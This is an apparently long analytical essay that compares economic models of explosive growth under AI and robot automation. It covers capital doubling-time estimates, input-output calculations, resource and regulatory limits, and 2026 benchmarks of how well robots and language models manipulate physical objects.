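The models above divide inputs into people and machines. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, instead divide them into action and instruction. Producing anything requires some physical action, which uses energy, and some instructions for that action, which are information:

Y = F(X, S)

X is "hardware", meaning the physical work of people and machines. S is "software", meaning the cognitive work of people and computer programs. For example, moving a wrench is part of X, while deciding how to move it is part of S. People and machines can replace each other within X or within S, but action can't replace instruction, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) between X and S is below 1. "Mechanisation" means replacing muscles, which began on a large scale with the Industrial Revolution, and "automation" means replacing thought, which began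 around 1980.

Growiec's 2025 slides set σ between hardware and software at 0.83, with a weight of 0.44 on hardware. If hardware stayed fixed, unlimited software could then raise output to about 60 times its base-year level. With the same weight and a σ of 0.5, the limit would be 2.3 times. The evidence for 0.83 is thin. Growiec set seven parameters to roughly match three facts about the United States between 1968 and 2019: average growth, labour's share of income and the extra pay for cognitive work. Other values of σ might match them equally well.

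The slides also treat human physical labour and physical capital as perfect substitutes. That is reasonable for lifting a load, but no software could make an existing crane or warehouse do a plumber's or a nurse's work. That work requires building different machines, so the relevant stock during takeoff is capital that AI can direct to do it, and there is still little of that capital.

A later version leaves out human physical labour altogether. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use:

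Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

K is physical capital, including robots and chips, and every machine needs either a human or an AI to operate it. H is human cognitive work, and G combines the instructions from people and AI. Once AI can give all the instructions and becomes abundant, the supply of machines limits output, and the owners of physical capital receive nearly all income. Growth again settles at s·q − δ, where q is now output per machine when instructions are plentiful.

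This version describes an economy in which machines already do all the physical work. It has no term for human physical labour, so it can't show what happens while robots are scarce. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka acknowledge in a footnote that a shortage of machines for AI to operate could temporarily favour manual workers over cognitive ones. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes human physical labour in its general equation but drops it from the analysis of future scenarios. The 2024 version, which keeps it, is a better starting point for modelling the transition. A modeller could split the compute in Restrepo's model in the same way, into instructions and robot time.

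### Automating one task at a time

Robots won't become able to do all physical work on the same day. Latham-Proença's note therefore models the economy as a long list of necessary tasks, such as driving a truck, welding a joint and filing taxes. If machines do a share f of the tasks, output is:

Y = (K/f)^f × (AL/(1 − f))^(1−f)

Here A is the productivity of labour. The exponent on capital, f, is the share of tasks that machines do, so as f approaches 1, the human bottleneck disappears and output becomes proportional to capital. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1, which makes the remaining human tasks a weaker bottleneck than in Jones and Tonetti's model.

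A firm automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Machine costs fall at a steady rate, and some tasks start out further from that point than others. If most tasks are moderately difficult, f rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. In the central scenario, the whole process takes 15 years, with a few years for software and AI research and about another decade for construction, power, factories and regulation.

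The note uses a single rate of cost decline for software and robots. Suppose a desk task and a physical task each cost eight times as much to do by machine as by a person. If the machine cost of the desk task halves every year, firms will automate it after three years. If the machine cost of the physical task halves every three years, firms will automate it after nine, so for six years only the desk task would be automated. Davidson and Hadshar's estimates suggest that the rates for AI and robots could easily differ by that much.

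Latham-Proença interpolates between today's 2 percent growth and Korinek and Suh's 18 percent at full automation, because nobody has good enough data to calculate the growth path from falling costs. Automating half of the remaining human tasks gives 7.7 percent growth, and automating three-quarters gives 12.1 percent.

If half of all human work is cognitive, the note's growth rate for an economy with AI but no robots would be 7.7 percent. That rate can't be permanent. Latham-Proença points out that the task model keeps its diminishing returns as long as people have to do some of the tasks, and says the partial-automation figures apply only to the transition. The note also holds the importance of each task fixed. If machine-made goods become very cheap, people may spend more of their income on things only people can provide, which would make the remaining human tasks a larger part of the economy.

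### How well can anyone measure these numbers?

Each model depends on a quantity that economists have not measured well. Hanson's depends on the price trend of a complete machine worker, for which the trend in chip prices is a poor proxy. Mookherjee and Ray's depends on the share of robot-production work that robots could do themselves. Growiec's depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between physical action and instruction, and Latham-Proença's depends on machine costs for each task.

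All the models that end in proportional growth also need a value for q. Dividing annual US output of about 29 trillion dollars by capital of 70 trillion gives a rough figure of 0.4 for today. But people do most of the work in that economy, and replacing them would take robots and chips that are not counted in the 70 trillion, which would lower q. Running machines all night and using AI to organise factories better would raise it.

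It is not clear which effect is larger. Latham-Proença knows of no credible estimate of q for a capital stock that includes robots, data centres, power systems, mines and factories, and so takes the 18 percent from Korinek and Suh. Economists can also approach the problem with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others.

The values for depreciation and q also need to come from the same economy. If a quarter of output is reinvested and depreciation is 5 percent, 18 percent growth requires a q of 0.92. Korinek and Suh get the same growth from a q of 0.5 because they assume much more investment. Two models can therefore produce the same growth rate with different assumptions about how productive robots are.

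### Land, energy and minerals

Proportional growth requires that the economy can produce more of every input. Robots can't produce more land, and mines and energy sources are also limited. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka's equation treats raw materials and energy as free and unlimited, or at least never scarce enough to limit output.

Trammell and Korinek add a fixed factor, which they call land, with a σ of 1 between it and everything else. More machines on the same land then bring diminishing returns, exactly as more machines with the same workers did at the beginning. Growth continues only if technology improves, at a rate of:

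Growth = (rate of technological progress) / (land's share of income)

They estimate the share of natural resources at below 5 percent. With technological progress of 1 percent a year, a 5 percent share would allow annual growth of 20 percent. In today's economy, where capital earns a third of income and labour, like natural resources, can't be produced, the same progress gives only 1.5 percent growth. A fixed factor with a small share therefore limits growth much less than human labour does.

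Without any progress, growth declines slowly. In the worked example, a 5 percent share for land would reduce output growth from 17 percent at the start to about 12 percent after 25 years.

Land slows growth much more if σ is below 1. Its share of income then rises towards 100 percent as machines multiply, and output approaches a fixed ceiling. Trammell and Korinek think this ceiling is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future, because the resource share of income is small and not noticeably rising. Rare-earth metals occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so the energy needed to extract them matters more than the amount in the ground. People use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight.

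That last margin is smaller than it sounds, because energy use would increase 5,000-fold in 47 years if it grew by 18 percent a year along with output. The economy would also have to build the solar panels, transmission lines and mines fast enough, and a shortage of any of them could slow growth long before the economy used all the available sunlight. Unlike land, though, these are all things robots could help to build.

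## How fast could the economy grow if machines did the physical work too?

Once machines can make every input, growth settles at s·q − δ, and forecasting it requires a good estimate of q, the output that each dollar of capital produces in a year. Davidson and Hadshar's 2025 note for Forethought and Binder's *The AI industrial explosion*, a series he began publishing in 2026, both use US data to estimate a doubling time of about a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting one of their two methods.

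Both estimates start from an economy in which AI and robots can already do all the work that growth requires. Neither is a forecast of when that will happen.

### What a factory produces in a year

Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on a method that compares the value factories add each year with what the factories are worth. Value added is sales minus the cost of materials and services bought from other firms. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, all in the form of new factories, the stock of factories could double in about a year, or in two years if it adds only $500 million.

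For US manufacturing in 2022, Davidson and Hadshar give value added of $2.6 billion and physical capital of $5.4 billion. Both figures should be in trillions. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2022) put all the country's fixed assets at about $87 trillion that autumn, so $5.4 trillion would give manufacturing a plausible 6 percent. Hotels and other accommodation alone had $588 billion of fixed assets in 2023, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces official data. The slip doesn't affect the ratio, and 5.4 divided by 2.6 is about two years. (The note also prints the formula upside down, with value added divided by capital.)

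Simple division leaves out compounding. If new equipment starts work at once and helps to build the next batch, a stock that yields 48 percent a year doubles in 1.4 years. If a tenth of the equipment also wears out each year, the doubling time rises to 1.8 years. Two years is therefore a reasonable estimate from the data.

Davidson and Hadshar adjust an estimated doubling time of two years down to one. Human labour is roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, and robots would also cost money, but they think running factories day and night would more than make up for this. They add that AI managers might cut the doubling time by a further factor of 2 to 4. The evidence for such large gains from better management is thin, and without them the estimate stays closer to two years.

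Another weakness of the method is that it counts only the capital inside factories. Factories buy electricity, ore and transport from other industries, which would have to double their power plants, mines and trucks too. In addition, many factories make products like breakfast cereal and cannot switch to making turbines.

### What a robot earns

The other method is to estimate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. Davidson and Hadshar start with a US manual worker who earns $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with good AI control, be twice as productive as the average worker, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

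Binder calculates a six-week payback by assuming a similar value for the robot's work but a much lower price. A robot that never stops works 8,760 hours a year, which is worth $262,800 at $30 an hour, so a $30,000 robot earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. That price assumes production on the scale of the car industry.

Robots would take longer to double in number than to pay back their price, however. The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner spreads the factory's cost over many years. Davidson and Hadshar point out that if robots had to double within a year, their price would have to cover an entire new factory in that year. If owners normally spread the cost over ten years, this part of the price would rise tenfold. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks rather than in one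 to two years. Allowing for both problems, they lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the expensive human thinking that goes into making a robot.

The $30 an hour that a robot earns also depends on workers being scarce, and a few hundred million robots would end that scarcity. The six-week figure is good evidence that firms would want robots, but weak evidence of how fast an economy could make them.

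The Forethought note gives inconsistent figures for the first robot doubling time: "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The longer figure fits better with the note's historical examples of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which each doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

### How much could growth accelerate?

If robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the robot doubling time halves. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. For the economy as a whole, it has taken about three doublings.

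The table shows what this would mean if the first doubling took a year and each later doubling were shorter by the same proportion.

| Doublings of the stock before the doubling time halves | Time for a thousandfold increase | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Robots never get easier to make | 10 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 15 weeks |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 6.5 weeks |
| 1 | 2 years | 17 hours |

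The bottom row is impossible with anything like present technology, since nobody can open a mine in 17 hours. Experience curves describe how costs have fallen over long periods and don't include a limit on the speed of construction.

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate an upper limit on how fast robots could multiply. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are probably too simple to build a modern economy. Fruit flies have brains, and in good conditions their numbers can double in days. Rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks, probably with the help of very small machines, because small things are quicker to build. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion* made a similar argument, estimating that a machine shop that copies itself could double in about five weeks if everything in it were a fifth of its normal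 size.

Flies and rats show that fast replication is physically possible. But they eat food that other organisms have already made, while an industrial economy has to extract its materials from rock.

Davidson and Hadshar also check whether robots would improve enough before their numbers reached a physical limit. If 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth powered robots that used 100 watts each, as a human body does, there could be 100 trillion of them. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far, so the number could grow a billionfold, or double 30 times. If the time needed to double the number of robots halved after every three doublings, it would fall from a year to a few hours.

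That calculation depends heavily on starting from almost no robots. Power stations and mines start from a much larger base. The world already uses about one ten-thousandth as much energy as it receives in sunlight, so reaching 5 percent would take only about nine doublings. If energy equipment improved at the same central rate, its doubling time would fall from a year to about a month and a half, or to about three and a half months at the slowest rate in Davidson and Hadshar's range. They acknowledge that any capital that improves more slowly than robots could hold back the rest, and energy looks like a good candidate. Doubling times of months therefore seem easier to defend than doubling times of days.

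### An economy as a set of recipes

Binder's method covers the whole supply chain, which addresses the main weakness of the factory estimate. It uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other industry. Binder says the economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s and US military planners later used them to study how fast industry could mobilise for war.

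The calculation in *The AI industrial explosion* has four steps:

1. For each of 398 US industries, find what it buys to produce a dollar of output. A car maker, for example, buys steel, glass and electricity. The tables are from 2017, the latest year available at this level of detail.
2. Find the buildings and equipment that each industry needs for a dollar of yearly output. Binder adds roads, water systems and public power plants, which private industry uses but doesn't own.
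3. Work out how much of that capital wears out each year. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value, and buildings lose 2 to 4 percent.
4. Assume that nobody consumes anything, and find the fastest rate at which every industry can grow together.

In symbols, the last step solves:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of yearly outputs, one for each industry. A contains the purchases from step 1, B the capital from step 2, and D the replacements from step 3. In the equation, industries use part of their output as materials and part to replace worn-out capital, and add the rest to their capital. g is the Von Neumann growth rate. Solving for g also gives the mix of industries that can sustain that rate.

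A made-up economy with only two industries, steel and machines, shows how this works. Machines are the only form of capital. Making a dollar's worth of machines uses 50 cents of steel. Producing a dollar of machines a year takes a dollar's worth of machines, and producing a dollar of steel a year takes three dollars' worth. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose the economy makes $100 of machines a year, which takes $50 of steel. The steel industry needs $150 of machines to produce that steel, and the machine industry needs $100 of machines itself, for a total of $250. Of the $100 of new machines, $25 replace worn-out ones and $75 add to the stock. The stock therefore grows by 75/250, or 30 percent a year, and the economy doubles every 2.3 years.

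Davidson and Hadshar's ratio suggests growth of 50 percent before depreciation and 40 percent after it if one applies it only to the machine factories, which add $50 of value with $100 of capital. The true rate is lower because making steel takes so much capital.

Running machines at night would also speed up growth in this example. If every machine produced one and a half times as much by running longer, the economy would need only $167 of machines for the same output, and growth would rise from 30 to 50 percent. This assumes, as Binder mostly does, that machines wear out with age rather than use. He calculates that if they wore out with use instead, growth would be only about 2.5 percentage points lower with factories running round the clock.

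### What happens when robots aren't free?

Binder first calculates growth with free labour, then adds two industries, one that makes robots and one that supplies computing. Each firm must buy 10 cents' worth of robot for every dollar of yearly physical wages it replaces, since a $30,000 robot does the work of about four full-time employees. Every dollar of wages replaced, physical or cognitive, also requires about 5 cents' worth of data centre.

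The table lists continuous growth rates, so 0.56 means output rises by 75 percent over a year. "Round the clock" allows for maintenance and other unavoidable stoppages.

| Assumptions | Growth rate, present shifts | Growth rate, round the clock | Doubling time, round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Firms pay for robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 11 months |
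| The same, with costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 12 months |
| The same, with construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with people consuming part of output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots makes little difference to growth at Binder's prices, because robots cost little compared with the buildings they work in and are a small part of what a fast-growing economy produces. In the fastest-growing mix, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4 percent of output and data centres 0.5 percent. Construction rises from 4.7 percent of output today to 19.5 percent, and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent.

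If robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, growth would fall from 0.56 to 0.33 a year with present shifts, and from 0.79 to 0.46 with round-the-clock work. This fall of about 40 percent is significant, contrary to Binder's article, but the economy would still double in a year and a half to two years.

Computing is the less certain of the two costs. Binder assumes that a data-centre server costing $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, can replace 130 workers. On his figures it would pay for itself in about two and a half weeks, though he says one week. The estimate he uses for the computing needed to match a brain has a plausible range spanning a factor of 10,000, so his tenfold test doesn't cover the worst case. But the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling fast.

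Consumption reduces growth more than any other item in the table. In the standard economic model of saving that Binder uses, people choose a growth rate of roughly:

(maximum growth rate − impatience) / η

The parameter η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Binder cites estimates between 1 and 2. With no impatience and a maximum rate of 0.59, growth would be 0.59 if η is 1 and about 0.30 if η is 2.

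He thinks competition might push investment higher than this model predicts. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the output after two years. But reinvesting everything would leave citizens nothing to consume, so the rows without consumption are upper limits rather than forecasts. With consumption and present shifts, growth is about 26 percent a year, just below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

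Binder found similar results for other rich countries. Using coarser data and assuming that labour is free, he found rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with 0.54 for the United States. He excluded Ireland and the United Kingdom because their figures looked unreliable. The similarity between countries makes it unlikely that a quirk of US statistics explains the result, but it doesn't test the assumption that robots can do the work.

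### Delays and energy

A half-built factory ties up steel and concrete without producing anything. At today's growth rates this costs little, but an economy that doubles every year gives up far more by waiting. Binder illustrates this with a single industry whose growth rate g satisfies:

g = a × e^(−gT)

Here a is the growth rate without delays and T is the delay in years. If a is 0.8, a one-year delay cuts growth to 0.49, and a two-year delay cuts it to 0.38. Making the factories twice as productive would double a to 1.6, but with a one-year delay, growth would rise only from 0.49 to 0.75, still below the original 0.8.

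The table above assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Because builders use materials gradually, a six-month delay corresponds to about a year of construction. That seems reasonable for factories, most of which take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Power plants often take longer. A two-year delay for all structures would cut Binder's rate for round-the-clock work from 0.79 to 0.49, before accounting for resources or consumption.

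Energy is a more serious constraint than metals. Doubling the capital stock would require mining about as much copper as people have ever mined, and from poorer ores. However, aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

Oil is different because people burn most of it. He estimates that about 1,500 billion barrels remain recoverable. Building an economy twice the present size would use 700 to 1,000 billion of them, and one five times the size would use 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Coal could last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

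The alternative is to electrify. Assuming projected 2030 costs and factories that run round the clock, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.50 if nuclear plants supply all the power, and 0.45 if solar panels do, with four hours of battery storage. Four hours of storage will not get a solar grid through a winter night, so the solar figure is too high. Wind gives 0.65, but that figure leaves out the cost of backup for calm days.

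These rates are well below the 0.70 in the table, which is supposed to include the cost of replacing fossil fuels. If growth starts from the nuclear figure of 0.50, and delays and consumption reduce it by the same proportions as before, it falls to about 0.23. The economy would then double every three years, growing about eight times as fast as today but much more slowly than if it doubled every year.

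### Would the methods of 2017 still apply?

Binder's tables describe factories that firms designed for human workers. He argues that this makes his estimate conservative, and in the third part of *The AI industrial explosion* he tries to measure by how much. He estimates that the maximum growth rate with only existing or older technology is between 1 and 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

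The most convincing change is to stop building things that only people need, since automated firms could do without most offices, canteens and payroll departments. Binder finds that this raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88, after accounting for construction delays.

He also suggests making equipment cheaper and less durable. If the economy doubles every year, it will be a billion times larger by the time a 30-year machine wears out, so there is little point in paying for durability. Bringing average plants closer to the best ones and using more labour in place of machinery would raise the rate further. With all four changes, the rate reaches about 1.3 to 1.4, but he admits several of the numbers are uncertain.

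Old production methods support faster growth than new ones. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with US tables going back to 1947 and found that the maximum rate has more than halved since then. Firms spent those decades replacing workers with machinery, so they now need more capital for each unit of output. A steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment is expensive to run with people but could be cheap to run with robots. When he allowed the model to use the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, and included some of the other improvements, the rate rose as high as 1.8.

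These gains depend on robots being very cheap. A labour-intensive mill needs more robots, so the advantage of old methods would shrink if robots cost ten times as much. The faster rates also leave out consumption, and Binder has not recalculated the effects of resource depletion for the new mix of methods. The 2017 methods are probably not the fastest possible, but the range of 1 to 2 is much less certain than the original estimate.

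### The years before fast growth

An economy can't immediately grow at its maximum rate, because it starts with the wrong mix of industries. The United States has plenty of shops and houses but makes few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder models the transition with 71 industries. A planner decides what to build next without letting consumption fall below today's level.

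Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Energy is the slowest of the important industries to grow, because it is already large and expanding it takes a lot of capital. Binder therefore uses energy output as a rough measure of the size of the economy. The table shows how long the economy, by this measure, takes to grow when factories run round the clock.

| Share of output reinvested | Construction delay | Energy output doubles after | Energy output quadruples after |
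|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | More than 10 years |

With half of output reinvested and a half-year delay, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, or average growth of about 17 percent a year. The second takes 2.3 years, or about 35 percent a year. So even in a fully automated economy, growth by this measure might not become explosive for several years.

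Converting existing buildings to new uses would save a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and houses are poorly suited to factory work. Reinvesting more than about 70 percent does not help either, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster.

A slow start by investors would delay growth only modestly. In a simpler version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13 percent of GDP a year into a separate automated sector, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1 percent. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about seven years because the automated sector grows by reinvesting its own output.

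Binder expects the early years to feel more like a shortage than a boom in living standards. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, so the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. The number of people working in factories might also rise for a while.

The model also starts from a generous assumption, that the economy is already mature and automated, with working robots and AI that can control them. Learning to run the first automated building sites would take extra time. However, firms will probably have built some robots and a lot of power plants before full automation arrives, which would shorten the transition.

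### What if robots can't do everything?

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) compares the economy to a car. Some parts might cope with 300 miles an hour, but the parts that could not would limit the car's top speed. This is the same idea as Jones and Tonetti's weak links, and a natural objection to a model that assumes full automation.

Binder replies with an example in which people still have to do one task in twenty. Workers freed from the other nineteen tasks can move to the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. He expects that someone would have automated the last task by then. Growing 20-fold would take about five years at a growth rate of 0.59 per year and nearly ten at 0.32.

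The example leaves out substitution between tasks, so it is conservative in that respect, but it assumes that everyone can do the remaining task. If that task were repairing chip-making equipment and only one worker in twenty could learn it, the economy could not grow at all without more automation.

Binder replies more convincingly that most of the tasks people mention have nothing to do with making machines. Robots may never be good at calming a confused patient or arguing in court, but neither task is needed to produce steel. Only weak links within mining, energy, construction and manufacturing could stop machines from multiplying.

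Chip production might be one of those. In a comment posted as djbinder, he answered that chips are a small share of the physical capital an automated economy needs, and that firms could compensate for long lead times by building more capacity. He added that he had not studied this in detail, and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry. Input-output tables can hide such a bottleneck because they record how much firms spend on an input, so a cheap part that only one supplier can make looks the same as one that anyone can make.

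### Physical output and GDP

Binder forecasts physical output, such as tonnes of steel and numbers of machines. He avoids converting it into GDP because full automation would change prices so much that GDP figures could mislead. This makes his results hard to compare with economists' forecasts, and part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things.

Suppose machine-made goods grow by 60 percent a year and services that only people can provide grow by 2 percent. To calculate GDP growth, statisticians weight the growth of each part of the economy by its share of spending. If people spend half their money on each, GDP grows by 31 percent. If goods become so cheap that they account for only a tenth of spending, GDP grows by about 8 percent, even though the output of goods is still growing by 60 percent.

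*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the US think tank FAI, gives a good reason to expect spending to shift this way. Machines can already pour coffee, yet people still pay for a barista. As customers get richer, they spend more on human service even when they don't need it. Binder accepts that human services would become relatively expensive but says this would not stop physical production from growing. Both can be right, because in the long run demand for human services could hold down GDP growth without slowing the production of machines.

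People's preference for human service would probably limit GDP growth less in the early years, because GDP includes investment. If an economy puts half its output into new factories and power plants, these will make up a large part of GDP however much people value being served by a human.

FAI also doubts that anyone would keep building factories if consumers didn't want the products. If owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. This objection is stronger against decades of explosive growth than against the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Governments might also keep buying weapons long after demand for consumer goods was met.

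The think tank also objects that explosive growth requires output to rise exactly in proportion to capital, and that if returns diminish even slightly, growth eventually slows. That is mathematically correct, but the slowdown can take a long time to arrive, as the earlier example with a 5 percent share for land showed.

### Would governments allow it?

None of these calculations accounts for governments restricting the robots. Binder thinks governments would delay an industrial explosion by regulating it but would struggle to prevent one. If one US state banned the robots, factories would move to another, and if the whole United States banned them, China could end up with a far larger industrial base. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

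Such competition makes a worldwide ban hard to sustain, but it doesn't guarantee fast growth. European governments have restricted genetically modified crops for decades while other countries grew them, although the gain they gave up was tiny compared with the gain from doubling industry every year or two. Waiting for permits could also slow growth in countries that welcome robots. The fastest rates in the third part of Binder's series assume that firms spend no time waiting for approval.

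Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because input-output tables can show that the need for steel, power and machines would not prevent the economy from doubling every few years, but not whether a robot can wire a building or whether a planning committee will approve the work.

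## How close are robots to doing physical work, and how fast could they be built?

As of February 2026, no robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer, a much easier task than wiring a building. But robots were already unloading containers and inspecting undersea cables without human control, and their abilities have improved quickly since then. Even if robots could do most manual work tomorrow, factories would need years to make them in large numbers.

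### Where robots work on their own

Most industrial robots still repeat pre-programmed movements. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) looked instead at robots that perceive their surroundings, make decisions and act without human control. They reviewed the evidence on 14 tasks and graded each on a five-level scale.

| Grade | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; underwater inspection |
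| In pilot use | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Works in the lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Severe limits even in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Only fragments of the task shown | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

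Robots do best where the surroundings are predictable or small errors don't matter. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass. Warehouses suit robots because companies can arrange the space around the machine. Amazon's Vulcan arm handles items from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls for a person when it gets stuck. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots of this kind succeed more than 99 percent of the time.

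Success rates are lower elsewhere. In an hour-long uncut video, a humanoid made by Figure sorted packages about four times slower than a person, with a claimed accuracy of 95 percent. Robots from Physical Intelligence successfully folded T-shirts and shorts 95 percent of the time, and harder items such as jeans 75 percent of the time. DYNA Robotics has folded over 200,000 towels for paying customers, who accepted 99 percent of them, though towels vary little in shape.

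A robot that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time is too unreliable for a long job. If it can't correct its own mistakes, it will finish a 20-step job only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it will finish 82 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, 98 percent of the time.

Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, or coping with objects and places that were not in the training data. Physical Intelligence's robot could unlock a door and a lockbox it had probably practised on, but nobody had demonstrated that it could open a different lock. Laundry and tidying are partial exceptions, since the company's robots have done both in unfamiliar homes.

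Poor transfer matters a lot for the growth models because construction makes up almost a fifth of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Every building site is different and changes from day to day, and construction robots so far mostly do single steps, such as bricklaying or surveying. Mining is further ahead, with thousands of self-driving haul trucks already at work.

Robots are also typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. A robot that runs 20 hours a day, seven days a week, works 3.5 times as many hours as a full-time employee, so at these speeds it does the work of about 0.35 to 1.2 employees. Davidson and Hadshar assumed in their payback calculation that a robot would do the work of six people.

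Dexterity may be less of a barrier than some roboticists expected. In *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of the "Robot Olympics", a set of household challenges, told Scientific American he had thought that using a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, after learning from demonstrations by people who controlled them remotely. This is evidence against Brooks's argument that robots can't learn dexterity without better touch sensors. But Rivière and Denain report that the robots succeeded only about 52 percent of the time across the company's Olympic tasks, and that the robot using the key was about five times slower than a person.

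### Do robot abilities double every two months?

In its November 2026 editorial in Infobae, *The Economist* also wrote that by one measure, the physical abilities of language models connected to robots are doubling every two months. It did not name its source, but this was most likely *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which found a doubling time of 53.9 days.

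Most of the robots in Epoch AI's evaluation use AI models trained specifically for robotics. Leet and colleagues instead tested nine general-purpose language models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on a real pair of robotic arms. The six tasks included stacking bowls, putting the cap on a pen and storing objects in a safe. A model received images from three cameras, selected where to move the grippers, and used the result to select the next move, for up to 40 moves. Unfinished tasks earned partial credit. For example, putting two of the three objects in the safe scored 50 percent.

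Each model attempted each task 20 times. The researchers fitted an exponential trend to the scores of every model that had set a record when it came out. The 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time was 36 to 60 days.

The trend can't continue for long on this test, because the best models already averaged 45 to 48 percent and scores can double only once more. The data also cover only July to October 2026, which is little more than two doublings. A model with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as useful, because the score mostly reflects how much a model gets done in 40 moves, and even the best models seldom completed a whole task. The two-month doubling time is good evidence that progress is fast, but we can't use it to predict when a robot will be able to do a plumber's job.

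Speed and cost also improved. In about two months, the best rate rose from 12 to 54 completed steps an hour, and the lowest AI cost per step fell from $2.36 to $0.38. But no model was both fast and cheap. The fastest version of Astra completed a step every 1.1 minutes at $4.51 per step, or about $245 an hour. The cheapest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cost about $5.50 an hour but took over four minutes per step. Binder's growth estimates assume that computing costs far less than the wages it replaces, which is not yet true for the fastest models.

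Other tests confirm that models are better at planning and moving around than at handling objects. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine earned full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none got a single item of laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in the rack. Overall scores are still improving rapidly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, scored 46. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) analysed 12 sets of handling tasks and found that models were also weak at grasping and aligning objects there, but good at recognising things and recovering from mistakes.

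A model's results also depend heavily on how engineers connect it to the robot. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated kitchen tasks. The models completed at most 5.5 percent of the tasks when they directed a robot arm themselves. They did much better when supervising a controller trained for the purpose, but the controller did better still on its own.

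Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment where better control software let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. Astra then stood three bottles upright in 10 out of 10 attempts, up from 5 out of 10. The typical time fell from 17 minutes to 4, and the AI cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13. These gains didn't require a better model, so ordinary engineering could probably bring more.

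The choice of tasks also affects the results. Astra briefly ranked first on the simulated version of RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 robot tasks, ahead of specialised robot models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* attributes this to tasks that required general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Astra struggled with precise movements, and it might not have ranked first if the benchmark had included a couple more tasks that required them.

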